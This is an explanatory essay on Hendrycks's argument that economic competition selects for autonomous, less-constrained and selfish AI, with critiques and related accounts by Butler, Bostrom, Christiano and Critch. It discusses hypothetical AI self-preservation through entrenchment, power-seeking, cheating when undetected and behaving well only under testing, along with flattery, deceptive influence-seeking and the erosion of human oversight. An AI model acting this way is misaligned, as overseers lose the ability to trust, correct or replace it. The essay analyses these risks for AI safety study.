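# Does economic competition favour autonomous AI over humans? The natural-selection argument and its critics

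## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know first?

Proponents of the natural-selection argument about artificial intelligence (AI) expect competition to shape how much power people give AI systems and which systems get it. They reason that a firm or government that lets AI make more of its decisions, under fewer limits, will work faster and more cheaply than its rivals, so it will grow while they shrink or copy it. Over time, AI systems that people cannot supervise or correct very well could come to make many important decisions, even if nobody wanted that. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, made the case at length in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

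Suppose two online shops, Ashby and Barlow, both use AI to set prices and reorder stock, and differ in only one rule. At Ashby an employee must approve each decision before it takes effect, while at Barlow the AI acts alone. Ashby's approver draws a salary, needs a few minutes for each price and is unavailable at night, whereas Barlow can change prices at any hour. If the AI rarely makes an expensive mistake, Barlow can sell a little more cheaply and attract customers from Ashby. Ashby's manager must then either drop the approval rule or lose trade, and in both cases people approve a smaller share of the decisions in that line of business. But if the approver catches enough costly errors to cover the salary, Ashby grows instead.

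An *AI agent*, in this debate, is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. *Autonomy* is the share of decisions that an AI system takes without a person approving them, so it comes in degrees. *Oversight* is the work people do to check, correct or stop an AI system, before or after it acts. A *side-constraint* is a limit on how the system may pursue its goal, such as "do not break the law". Oversight and side-constraints can vary separately. Barlow could let its AI act alone under strict instructions never to mislead a customer, and Ashby could employ a clerk who approves, without scrutiny, every decision of a system that has no instructions about honesty.

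As of October 2026, firms use agents mainly for computing and office work. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of companies, covers tools from chatbots and coding agents to systems that carry out a whole chain of tasks on their own. Respondents use agents most in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the survey. Service operations and product development follow at 9 per cent each, marketing and sales at 8 and human resources at 7. Strategy and corporate finance, legal and compliance work, and supply chains come last at 5 per cent each. Hendrycks expects AI eventually to take the high-level decisions now reserved for chief executives, but so far strategy is among the functions where firms use agents least. The survey figures also don't show how many decisions agents take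 without approval, which is the quantity the argument is about.

### Two claims that writers run together

One part of the argument, the displacement claim, is that AI displaces people as firms and governments move decisions from staff to machines. Another part, the constraint claim, is that AI with fewer limits on its conduct displaces AI with more. Hendrycks holds both. He expects AI to displace people because it will be cheaper, faster and more reliable than human labour. He expects less constrained AI to displace more constrained AI because it has more options. For example, a system that can break the law need not do so often, but it will do better when breaking the law is advantageous and nobody notices.

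The two claims are easy to confuse because Ashby's approver is both a worker and a limit on the AI. A shop that drops the approver moves a decision from a person to a machine and also removes a check on the machine. To separate the claims, suppose that both shops have dropped approval. Ashby instructs its AI never to break the law, and Barlow instructs its AI not to get caught breaking it, which is Hendrycks's example of a weakened side-constraint. The cost of a clerk's time no longer gives either shop an advantage. Barlow's advantage, if it has one, depends on how often cheating is profitable and on what happens to a shop when its customers or the police find out.

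The displacement claim could be true even if the constraint claim is false. If every shop automated its decisions, many workers would lose their say, but customers, insurers and courts might still make cheating so expensive that only honest and predictable systems sell. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue similarly in *The Selfish Machine?* that even ruthless market competition among AI systems need not favour selfish ones, because the people who select the systems may want docility and obedience.

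The constraint claim could also be true while the displacement claim is false. People might keep most decisions, perhaps because customers insist on dealing with a person or because AI remains poor at the hardest judgements, while the less scrupulous AI tools they use outsell the others. For example, a marketing manager might sign off every advertisement but find that software that slightly distorts the truth brings in more orders.

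Evidence that AI will displace humans is not evidence that loosely constrained AI will outcompete tightly constrained AI. A study in which AI does a job more cheaply than an employee bears only on displacement. So does McKinsey's finding that the share of respondents reporting a workforce decline was about half the share who had expected one in the previous year's survey. This is some reason to think displacement is slower than managers forecast, though a firm can hand decisions to AI without cutting jobs. Hendrycks's catastrophic conclusion needs both claims, because well-behaved AI that displaced people would only leave them with little to do, and people who had not been displaced could still discard badly behaved AI.

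### Selection without intention

Barlow's manager wants lower costs, and Ashby's manager wants to stay in business. Nobody at either company wants an economy without human approval. Each manager intends their own decisions, but not the combined result of all the managers' decisions. An outcome comes about by intention when somebody aims at it and brings it about, and by selection when it results from which variants last and spread, whatever anybody was aiming at.

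A manager's refusal to go along therefore has less effect than one might hope. Suppose Ashby's manager believes a person ought to approve each decision, and keeps the rule. The two shops start with equal sales, but Ashby's grow by 5 per cent a year and Barlow's by 10. Barlow makes about 72 per cent of their combined sales after twenty years and about 91 per cent after fifty. Most of those sales are then at prices no person approved, even though Ashby has never had a bad year and its manager has never given in. The result depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If Barlow grows at 6 per cent instead of 10, its share after twenty years is only about 55 per cent, and a great deal else could happen to the two shops in that time.

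Refusal fails in this example because the rival does not have to refuse too. If a law required both shops to have a person approve each decision, Barlow would lose its advantage and the process would stop. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent the competitive struggle, though he thinks it would need to be on an unprecedented scale.

### Natural selection and Lewontin's conditions

Natural selection changes a population when variants with some traits leave more copies or successors than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, and the cubs inherit the long legs. After enough generations, most wolves have long legs, without any wolf planning the change.

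The American biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's reasoning to three principles. Individuals differ; the different sorts survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Hendrycks restates them in a form that fits things which do not have parents:

- *Variation*: the members of the population differ in their traits. Some wolves have longer legs, and some shops let AI act alone.
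- *Retention*: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones. Cubs take after their parents, and a shop mostly does this year what it did last year.
- *Differential fitness*: different variants spread at different rates.

*Fitness* here means the rate at which a variant is copied, kept in use or imitated, whatever its merit. Hendrycks points out that buyers may adopt an AI system that only appears useful, and such a system is as fit as a useful one for as long as it appears useful.

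Lewontin pointed out that the three conditions do not require genes or any other particular mechanism of inheritance. He wrote that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents for cultural reasons. The conditions do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use undergo natural selection if one divides faster than the other. Similarly, if Ashby and Barlow are in a growing market, the one that grows more slowly loses market share even if its sales do not fall.

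The conditions for natural selection are general enough that people apply them to ideas, products and firms. Teachers pass on some ideas more than others, and each generation of pupils learns something close to what its teachers knew. Hendrycks describes modern chemistry as in many ways a descendant of alchemy. His example of a product is the web browser. Browsers differed in features, and each release kept most of the code and design of the one before. Users moved from Internet Explorer to Google Chrome until Microsoft ended Internet Explorer and built its next browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Firms fit the conditions less neatly because they seldom have anything like offspring. Boudry and Friederich similarly count empires and human societies as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Hendrycks replies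 to this sort of worry that retention requires only that each version resemble the last, not that anything be copied.

Even if AI systems or firms meet the conditions for natural selection, autonomy may not spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noticed that a trait can fail to spread even when it goes with having many offspring and offspring on average resemble their parents. This happens when the parents with the most offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. For example, shops without approval might grow faster on average, and shops might on average keep their habits, but working without approval might still not spread if the fastest-growing unsupervised shops bring approval back once they are large and have more to lose.

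A population can also meet the three conditions and settle into a mixture, because each type does better when it is rare. If some customers will pay extra for a human decision, the fewer shops offer one, the more of those customers each will get. Human approval would then survive as a speciality. So whether Barlow's way of working takes over the whole trade depends on customers and costs, which the three conditions leave out. Boudry and Friederich also object that foresighted people choose which AI systems to keep, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and that this makes the process much less Darwinian than the evolution of wolves.

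### Butler and the economists

The idea that machines might supplant people by evolving is nearly as old as *On the Origin of Species* (1859). On 13 June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He proposed, in a mock-solemn tone, that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped plants and animals. Watches, he wrote, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He added that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, and that it was only a question of time before machines ruled.

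Butler noted that machines could not reproduce without people, an obstacle that still matters in the debate. He thought this tied the interests of machines and people together, but that people had every reason to remove the obstacle, since they would like nothing better than machines that made machines. He proposed destroying every machine at once. If readers thought that impossible, he wrote, this proved that their servitude had already begun. According to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the chapter "Book of the Machines".

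In today's terms, Butler made the displacement claim but not the constraint claim. He expected the machines to be free of jealousy and avarice, to have more self-control than people, and to treat people about as kindly as people treat their horses and dogs. Boudry and Friederich remark that many early predictions of this kind relied on a mistaken picture of evolution as a climb towards perfection, and Butler's prediction seems to rely on it too. Hendrycks agrees with Butler about who wins but takes the opposite view of the winner's character.

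By 1900 writers such as Walter Bagehot and Thorstein Veblen had applied selection to customs, nations and business firms. In 1950 the American economist Armen Alchian used it to explain how economists could predict what firms do without assuming that managers calculate well. He argued that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever the reasoning behind their choices, much as plants grow on the sunny side of a building without wanting to. His test was whether a firm made a profit, not whether it made the greatest possible profit, and the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) opens by quoting it. By that test Ashby can keep paying its approver as long as it covers its costs, even while Barlow makes more money.

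## How does the argument get from competition to unsafe AI?

Alchian wanted to explain which firms last. Hendrycks wants to predict what kind of AI those firms will end up using, and he rests his answer on two main premises: that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He infers that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Each premise contains several claims, and he supports some of them much better than others. Taken apart, the argument goes like this:

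1. There will be many AI agents, which differ from one another, resemble earlier agents and spread at different rates. Hendrycks argues for each part of this.
2. Competition will be so intense that these rates of spread, more than anybody's hopes for AI, decide which agents become influential. He offers a short history of AI research in support, but largely assumes the intensity.
3. Agents with fewer limits on their conduct will usually do better, and so spread faster. He takes this step inside a story that he calls fictional.
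4. AI will surpass people in nearly every skill, and will multiply and change faster. He argues for this from the speed of computers, and assumes that progress continues.
5. The processes that lead animals and people to help one another will not lead AI to help people. He argues for this one process at a time, mostly by analogy.
6. So the most influential AI agents will be selfish towards people.
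7. So people will lose control of AI, with consequences that could be catastrophic.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the premise about dominance, and steps 3 and 5 make up the premise about selfishness. Step 3 is the constraint claim, and the displacement claim depends mainly on step 4.

Hendrycks writes in the paper that selection "may" dominate, but in slides for his course on machine-learning safety he claims that it "will". The weaker claim supports only the conclusion that influential AI may be selfish.

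### What "selfish" means

Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because a lioness without young cubs mates again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, since the lions that carried it would have fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an organism's own information in this way, often at the expense of others. Neither a lion nor an AI system needs to intend this. A lion's information is its genes, and an AI system's would be its code, its trained parameters, or habits that later systems pick up from it.

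Hendrycks judges selfishness by whether behaviour spreads an agent's information, not by the agent's welfare. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but the sting is selfish at the level of genes because the bee's sisters and queen carry many of the same ones. By the same reasoning, Hendrycks calls AI agents selfish if they help each other but not people. Such agents might give resources to near-copies or sacrifice themselves for them, so selfishness does not require hoarding power or self-protection.

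Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly enough to include an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, and one that helps engineers build better AI that is harder to understand. A power loom that put weavers out of work would also count. If taking somebody's job is enough, the displacement claim already shows that AI will be selfish, and step 3 adds nothing. But the catastrophe he fears comes from agents that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off, and a machine can be cheap and fast without doing any of that. The argument therefore needs this narrower kind of selfishness before step 7, and only step 3 and the traits that go with it could establish it.

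### Lewontin's conditions in AI

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will vary. He expects them to improve gradually and spread as they improve, so that many exist at once, rather than a single AI going overnight from incompetence to mastery of everything. Individuals will adapt an assistant to their own needs, armies will want agents for defence, and companies will want agents that make money. Several agents can also work in parallel, and a group tends to be more accurate than a single agent.

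For the last point he cites Condorcet's jury theorem, on which a majority of fairly good judges is right more often than any one of them. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. But this holds only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Agents that different firms build on the same underlying model will tend to make the same mistakes, so a large number of agents may vary less than it seems. Hendrycks imagines the extreme case, in which a laboratory called OpenMind sells one safe algorithm to everybody. Selection would then have little variation to act on. He thinks this highly improbable, though a market in which a few developers supply nearly everyone would partly resemble it.

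Retention is easier to establish. Developers copy a system outright, modify an old version, or train a new one from scratch with the methods and data that worked last time, and rivals imitate whatever succeeds. Rapid change does not break the chain, Hendrycks argues, because each version still resembles the one just before it. He appeals to a formula that George Price published in 1970, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population:

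w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more successors. The second measures how much successors differ from their predecessors in that trait.

Suppose that 50 of 100 AI agents cut corners, and that each of them leaves 1.2 successors on average while each of the others leaves one. If every successor keeps its predecessor's habits, 60 of the 110 successors cut corners, and the share of corner-cutters rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. If developers instead train the habit out of one in ten of the corner-cutters' successors, 54 of the 110 cut corners, or about 49 per cent. The share then falls even though corner-cutters leave more successors and nine in ten of those successors keep the habit.

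Hendrycks says in the main text that any similarity between versions is enough for retention. In an appendix, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, he gives a stricter condition, under which the trait must help cause its own spread and later versions must not drift systematically away from it. Developers who correct each new version cause such drift. Some similarity between versions is therefore enough for selection to operate, but not for a particular trait to prevail.

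The condition that some systems spread more than others is the easiest to meet. Some systems sell better, their makers keep improving them, and competitors copy them, as other companies copied TikTok's short-video format.

### How strong the selection would be

Hendrycks concludes from these conditions that natural selection among AI agents is assured, and that the only open question is how intense it will be. But the direction of selection is also an open question, because the conditions would hold equally well in a population where buyers preferred honest and obedient agents.

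He says that fast adaptation, many different agents, and strong economic or international competition would make the pressure intense. He points out that a human generation lasts decades, whereas AI might go through millions or billions of generations in one human lifetime. But a generation adds to selection only if something favours some of its variants over others. Barlow learns whether a pricing agent makes money only as fast as customers buy things, so a thousand revisions in an hour would not mean a thousand rounds of selection by the market. Selection could go faster among agents that test one another in simulations, but the outcome would then depend on what the simulations reward.

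Hendrycks uses the history of AI methods as evidence that competition already erodes safety. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by searching an enormous number of moves under explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. In the 2010s the best programs began to use deep learning, in which a system adjusts millions of internal numbers by practice or from examples. AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than Deep Blue, but nobody can find the reason for a move just by inspecting the program. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. Hendrycks remarks that researchers used to talk of "designing" AI and now talk of "steering" it.

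This history shows developers giving up a safety property, the ability to inspect a system's reasoning, in return for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition made them do it. A single laboratory with no rivals would probably have changed methods too, because the old ones could not do what it wanted. The history also concerns oversight, not side-constraints such as honesty. Deep Blue was easy to inspect, but it had no occasion to be honest or dishonest. Hendrycks accepts that there are economic incentives to make AI safer and says the desire for performance outweighs them, but he doesn't try to measure either.

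### Fewer limits, more options

Suppose again that Ashby tells its agent never to break the law, and Barlow tells its agent only not to get caught. Anything that Ashby's agent may do, Barlow's may do as well, and Barlow's has some further options. If A is the set of actions open to the first agent, B the larger set open to the second, and v(x) the profit from an action x, then

max v(x) over B ≥ max v(x) over A.

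This is true whatever the profits are, because Barlow's agent can behave exactly like Ashby's until breaking the law is more profitable. Hendrycks's constraint claim rests on this reasoning. He also mentions a variant of the agent that accepts being caught whenever the fine is smaller than the profit.

The inequality compares the best action in each set, but an agent with more options may not pick the best one. Suppose Barlow's agent sees an illegal deal worth £5,000, and Barlow would lose £200,000 if the police found out. The deal pays on average only if the chance of discovery is below about 2.4 per cent. If the agent estimates the chance at 1 per cent when it is really 5, it will take the deal, and Barlow will lose more than £5,000 on average each time. Ashby does better with an agent that never considers such deals. So the step assumes that the agent judges risk well. This becomes more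 plausible as AI improves, which is the situation Hendrycks has in mind.

The inequality also assumes that an action is worth the same to both shops. If suppliers know that Barlow's agent will cheat them when it can, they may demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with it. Ashby then gets better terms because its agent has fewer options. Limits can be valuable when other people can see and rely on them, so Hendrycks's step works best where they can't. It also works well where the victims have no dealings with the shop, since they can't take their business elsewhere.

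Even a real advantage may be too small to matter much, since two shops that grow at nearly the same rate keep similar market shares for decades.

Hendrycks argues that punishment would not remove all the cheats. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating either, because many people behave well only when somebody might catch them. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm for this, and adds the case of Volkswagen, which installed software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. An AI that recognised when it was being tested could pass in the same way. Testing therefore removes only careless cheats, which is a good reason to doubt that a clean record shows a trustworthy agent. But this doesn't show that careful cheats earn more than honest agents. In the 2023 paper, that claim rests on the story,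 the logic of the larger set, and a remark that a business able to steal trade secrets undetected would have an edge over one that refuses to on principle.

### The traits that would spread

Besides weak side-constraints, Hendrycks lists traits that he expects to arise repeatedly in different AI systems, as eyes have arisen repeatedly in animals.

- *Usefulness*: people adopt an AI that does its job.
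- *Apparent usefulness*: training can produce this by accident. Developers reward a system for answers that people judge correct, so when the judges are mistaken they reward falsehoods, and the system may learn to flatter.
- *Self-preservation*: if one system is easy to switch off and another has worked its way into a firm's daily operations, the firm is more likely to keep the second.
- *Power-seeking*: an agent with more money and influence can achieve more for its user, and can also persuade or coerce people into keeping it.

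Hendrycks accepts that good traits such as accuracy, efficiency and simplicity also help AIs spread. His argument for self-preservation is persuasive because it doesn't require AIs to scheme. Companies already keep old software for years because replacing it would disrupt everything connected to it. But buyers who have been through this sometimes avoid products that would be hard to replace, and Hendrycks doesn't consider how much they would pay to avoid them. His argument for power-seeking is less persuasive. His appendix notes that an agent that hoards power may fare worse than one that shares it with others like itself, and gives the example of elephants, which evolved to be smaller and weaker where there were no predators.

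### AI compared with people

Computer chips operate between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. Hendrycks calculates that, at the lower figure, an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think about its reply for each second that a person took. AI could also read everything on a subject within hours and maintain millions of relationships, while a person manages between 100 and 200. It could copy itself exactly, whereas people need nine months and then about twenty years to produce a working adult. He adds that once programs could compete with people at Go, they soon surpassed them.

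Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make the same point in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by imagining a new human species whose members don't die of old age, think and act 30 per cent faster every year, and can produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars. After twenty years they would be about 190 times as fast as at the start, and ordinary people would be unlikely to still have much influence.

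The million-fold figure should be treated with caution, because the speed of a chip's switches is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks. A chip performs a vast number of operations to produce one word of a chatbot's answer. Chatbots write faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster.

An AI's fitness is how widely it is copied, which depends on more than its capability. Wheat has no intelligence, but it covers much of the world's farmland because people find it useful, and a brilliant AI that nobody trusted might have few copies. Capability would reliably lead to fitness only if buyers valued it above everything else or if AI no longer needed buyers. Hendrycks expects competition to bring about the first condition, and the second to follow once people have handed over enough control.

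### Why evolved cooperation would not protect people

Hendrycks considers the objection that natural selection has also produced altruism, as in vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and ants that spend their lives serving a queen. He replies that altruism is unstable by itself. In a population where everyone helps everyone, a selfish newcomer receives help and gives none, so it leaves more offspring and its kind spreads. Helping survives only where some mechanism returns the benefit to the helper or to others like it, and he considers whether each such mechanism would work between AI and people.

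*Reciprocity* means helping those who will help in return, or helping in order to earn a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks it would work while AI and people are roughly equal but stop once people have little left to offer, just as people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. In his slides he extends this to trade, which he expects to become less worthwhile for AI as it advances. But two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided they differ in what they are relatively good at. His argument therefore needs the further claim that AI would lose more than it gained by dealing with people at all. Hendrycks and colleagues make that claim because they think people would be too slow.

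*Kinship* favours help to relatives because relatives share genes. The usual condition, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, is that relatedness times the benefit to the recipient must exceed the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping them can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. The paper reverses this inequality, though it is correct in the slides. The error does not affect Hendrycks's conclusion that AI agents would favour one another over people, because the relatedness between an AI and a person is close to zero and hardly any benefit would be large enough. He remarks that people are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and that we would not want AI to treat us as we treat cows.

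*Group selection* favours groups whose members cooperate. But Hendrycks argues that a group of only AI agents would beat a mixed group as soon as the people in it stopped contributing. Competition between groups can also make members more hostile to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

*Moral reasoning* might make wiser agents kinder. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people have gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to strangers, and AI might go further. Hendrycks objects that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for people, and AI acts on them. He doubts that anyone should stake humanity's future on all four conditions holding. A utilitarian AI that wanted to maximise pleasure might replace people with machines that felt more of it for less energy, and a Kantian one might refuse to kill or deceive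 people without caring whether their lives went well. His objection is a convincing reply to the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it gives no reason to expect AI to be unkind.

He is more hopeful about incentives, consciences and coalitions against domineering individuals, which he treats as remedies.

All of these replies concern AI that no longer depends on people. Until then, people strongly affect an AI's fitness because they decide whether to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They write that people would at first select cooperative AI, and that the process would escape human control only once AI was running most things and dealing mainly with other AI. Hendrycks describes this as a loop, in which selfish agents take control away from people and the loss of control permits more selfishness. But the loop has to start while people are still choosing. Selfish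 traits must therefore spread among agents that people pick, pay for and can replace, either because the traits are profitable or because nobody notices them. The failure of reciprocity and kinship cannot explain this early spread, so the argument depends heavily on the side-constraint step.

### Selection and faulty training

Many writers on AI risk start from a flaw in training. Developers reward a system for good results, but it ends up with a goal nobody intended, perhaps because it comes to value a means as an end in itself. This kind of gap between what an AI pursues and what people want is called *misalignment*. In a well-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips tries to take over the world to make more of them. Hendrycks finds such accounts fragile because they depend on particular accidents. He also thinks a paperclip-maker would do badly among rivals that did not share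 its obsession.

An appendix to Hendrycks's paper compares the two views. It uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different goals will want the same means, such as money or continued operation. It uses *fitness convergence* for Hendrycks's idea that competing agents which can edit their own values will stop valuing anything except their own spread, because any other value is a handicap.

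| | Faulty training, as Hendrycks describes it | Hendrycks's evolutionary view |
|---|---|---|
| Model for advanced AI | An optimiser | A form of life |
| Intent | AI intends to disempower people | AI can be selfish with or without intent |
| The AI that matters | One system in a top laboratory's server room | Many agents acting in the world |
| Source of harm | A fanatical optimiser destroys us | Evolutionary forces erode us |
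| Image of the dangerous agent | An idiot savant | A selfish agent or an invasive species |
| Aligning an AI with a person | All we need | Not enough, because of group effects and malicious agents |
| Misalignment | Any amount means doom | Some amount is inevitable |
| What agents go after | Power | Fitness, meaning more energy to use or more room for their information |
| Shared tendency | Instrumental convergence | Fitness convergence |
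| Pursuit of one objective | To the extreme | Extremes can reduce fitness |
| What to prevent | An AI getting loose and suddenly wiping us out | People becoming a second-class species, and conflict among AI agents |
| Remedy | One airtight solution | Various social and technical measures |

Few people would hold all the beliefs in the middle column. The contrast is also sharper than it needs to be. Selection spreads traits that already exist, so competition can favour deceptive or power-seeking agents only after something else has produced them. Some would come from users who give weak instructions, but others would come from the training faults that Hendrycks sets aside. A reader who thinks such faults will be common therefore has more reason to accept his argument. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the two explanations as complementary. Their chapter on AI that pursues the wrong goals includes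 competition among agents as one way in which goals might drift.

### What the 2023 overview changes

The overview no longer uses natural selection to frame the whole case. It divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, accidents within organisations, and AI that escapes control. After sections on rivalry between armies and between companies, it describes the race again in terms of natural selection. It cuts the discussion of altruism down to reciprocity and moves the points about morality to a list of frequently asked questions.

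The main text repeats the side-constraint step from the fictional story but adds conditions. Agents that will break the law have an advantage if they are unlikely to be caught or the fines are not severe. A business that steals secrets or deceives regulators can gain on its principled competitors when doing so is very lucrative and hard to detect. These conditions make the step easier to defend, but it covers fewer cases, and how often the conditions hold is a factual question about each industry.

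The paper also gives evidence for step 2. It argues that people have only nominal influence over which AI wins, citing companies founded with good intentions. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a capped-profit structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which then decided that it too had to sell products. The paper concludes that such values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". These histories show competition changing how laboratories fund their work, but they show less about the AI itself, since the paper does not compare how the companies' systems behaved before and after the companies turned to commerce. The paper also counts AI that automates people's work as already selfish, again using the word in its broad sense.

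Their other evidence comes from older industries. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, rushed out the Pinto with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, racing Airbus, introduced a flight-control system without adequate testing or pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. The company behind the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, had been cutting maintenance and training as profits fell. These cases show that firms under commercial pressure sometimes neglect safety. They don't show that careless firms outgrew careful ones, as selection requires, and a jury held Ford liable. In their next chapter, they describe the Chernobyl reactor explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and a leak of anthrax from a Soviet laboratory, and stress that competitive pressure was low in all three. These two sets of disasters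 can't show how much competition adds to the risk, which would take accident rates for comparable organisations under strong and weak competition.

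## Who else predicts this outcome, and what do they say is being selected?

Hendrycks predicts that competition will take control away from people. Several writers described something similar before him, starting in 2004, and others have done so since. They disagree about what competition selects. Hendrycks means AI agents, while others mean digital minds, habits that an AI picks up in training, ways of running a business, or whole states. A remedy for one kind of selection may do nothing about another, so it helps to ask of each argument what varies, how the successful variants spread, and what decides which ones succeed.

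### Minds that copy themselves

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a population of minds running on computers, which might be digital copies of human brains or artificial from the start. Some play, make art and see friends, while others only work. Those that only work earn more, so they can buy more computers and run more copies of themselves, which work just as hard. Bostrom feared that the activities that make life worth living would disappear as a result, although nobody intended this. He also described a second route, in which minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because that is cheaper. The result could be a busy, complicated economy that contains nobody who is conscious, which he later compared to a Disneyland with no children.

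This is natural selection in the strict sense, because the minds differ, they copy themselves accurately, and their earnings determine whose copies multiply. No AI has to be misaligned for this to happen, since every mind may be doing exactly what it wants. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy that changed what it takes to multiply could prevent the outcome.

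Play could take a long time to disappear. Suppose the workers double in number every year, while the players, who spend a tenth of their income on enjoyment, grow by 90 per cent a year. If the two groups start out equal, the players still make up about 26 per cent of the population after twenty years, by which time the workers have multiplied a million times. At these rates the population would probably run short of energy or materials while there were still plenty of players. What happened next would depend on whether the workers could take the players' share.

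### Behaviour that training rewards

In *What failure looks like* (2019) Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, described selection that happens while developers train an AI system, even without a rival firm. Training tries out an enormous number of slightly different behaviours, and those that score well on some measure carry over into the next version.

Christiano expects the first trouble to come from optimising for what is easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. He argues that AI will widen this gap between the measure and the goal because it can search through far more ways of raising a number than people can. For a while people will spot the tricks and improve the measures, but eventually that job will become so complicated that only AI can do it, again by trial and error against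 something measurable. Investors would still own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers would mislead them about what their money was achieving. Because people would be getting richer in the meantime, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. Competition enters this account late, when some states try to slow down and fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano also worried about systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, because pleasing its developers is a good way to gain influence. Testing may not weed it out, because if developers give more power to systems that seem honest, a dishonest system does best by seeming honest. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He expected them to behave well until so much depended on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed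 at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack.

This explains where deceptive systems might come from before competition spreads them, which Hendrycks's argument does not. But it also makes competition less important, because a single laboratory with no rivals could produce an influence-seeker by careless training. Christiano presents both dangers as results of a failure to build AI that tries to do what its users intend, so a reader who thinks researchers will succeed has little reason to expect either.

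### Ways of doing business

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told a story in several versions in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies sell a management assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can manage their staff for them, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms strike deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all their workers, who leave on generous terms. The firms stop using banks because they are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that the firms are not pursuing human survival, they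 depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

In another version of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules boom until stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. The ending is the same each time, which Critch compares to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. His term for this is a "robust agent-agnostic process". In his story, firms and banks vary in how they do their work, and faster methods spread because firms buy the same software and slow firms lose trade. He argues that correcting or closing one company would not help much, since the others would carry on, and that it might be easier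 to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

An admiring reviewer objects in a comment on the post that every version assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation.

Christiano has a more basic objection. The firms in the story belong to shareholders, and he asks why a firm whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would ever stop benefiting them. Such a firm could reinvest most of its profits, still leave people enough to live on, and lose ground only slowly, as Bostrom's players do. Critch answers that boards will stop checking. At first each board meets its automated chief executive regularly and corrects it. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them, though every board wishes the others would stop doing the same.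 The board is then in the position of Ashby's manager, one level higher up. Christiano replies that an AI that drifts from its owners' wishes when they look away is misaligned, and that the remedy is to train it better. Critch would rather put the extra effort into helping firms and governments reach agreements.

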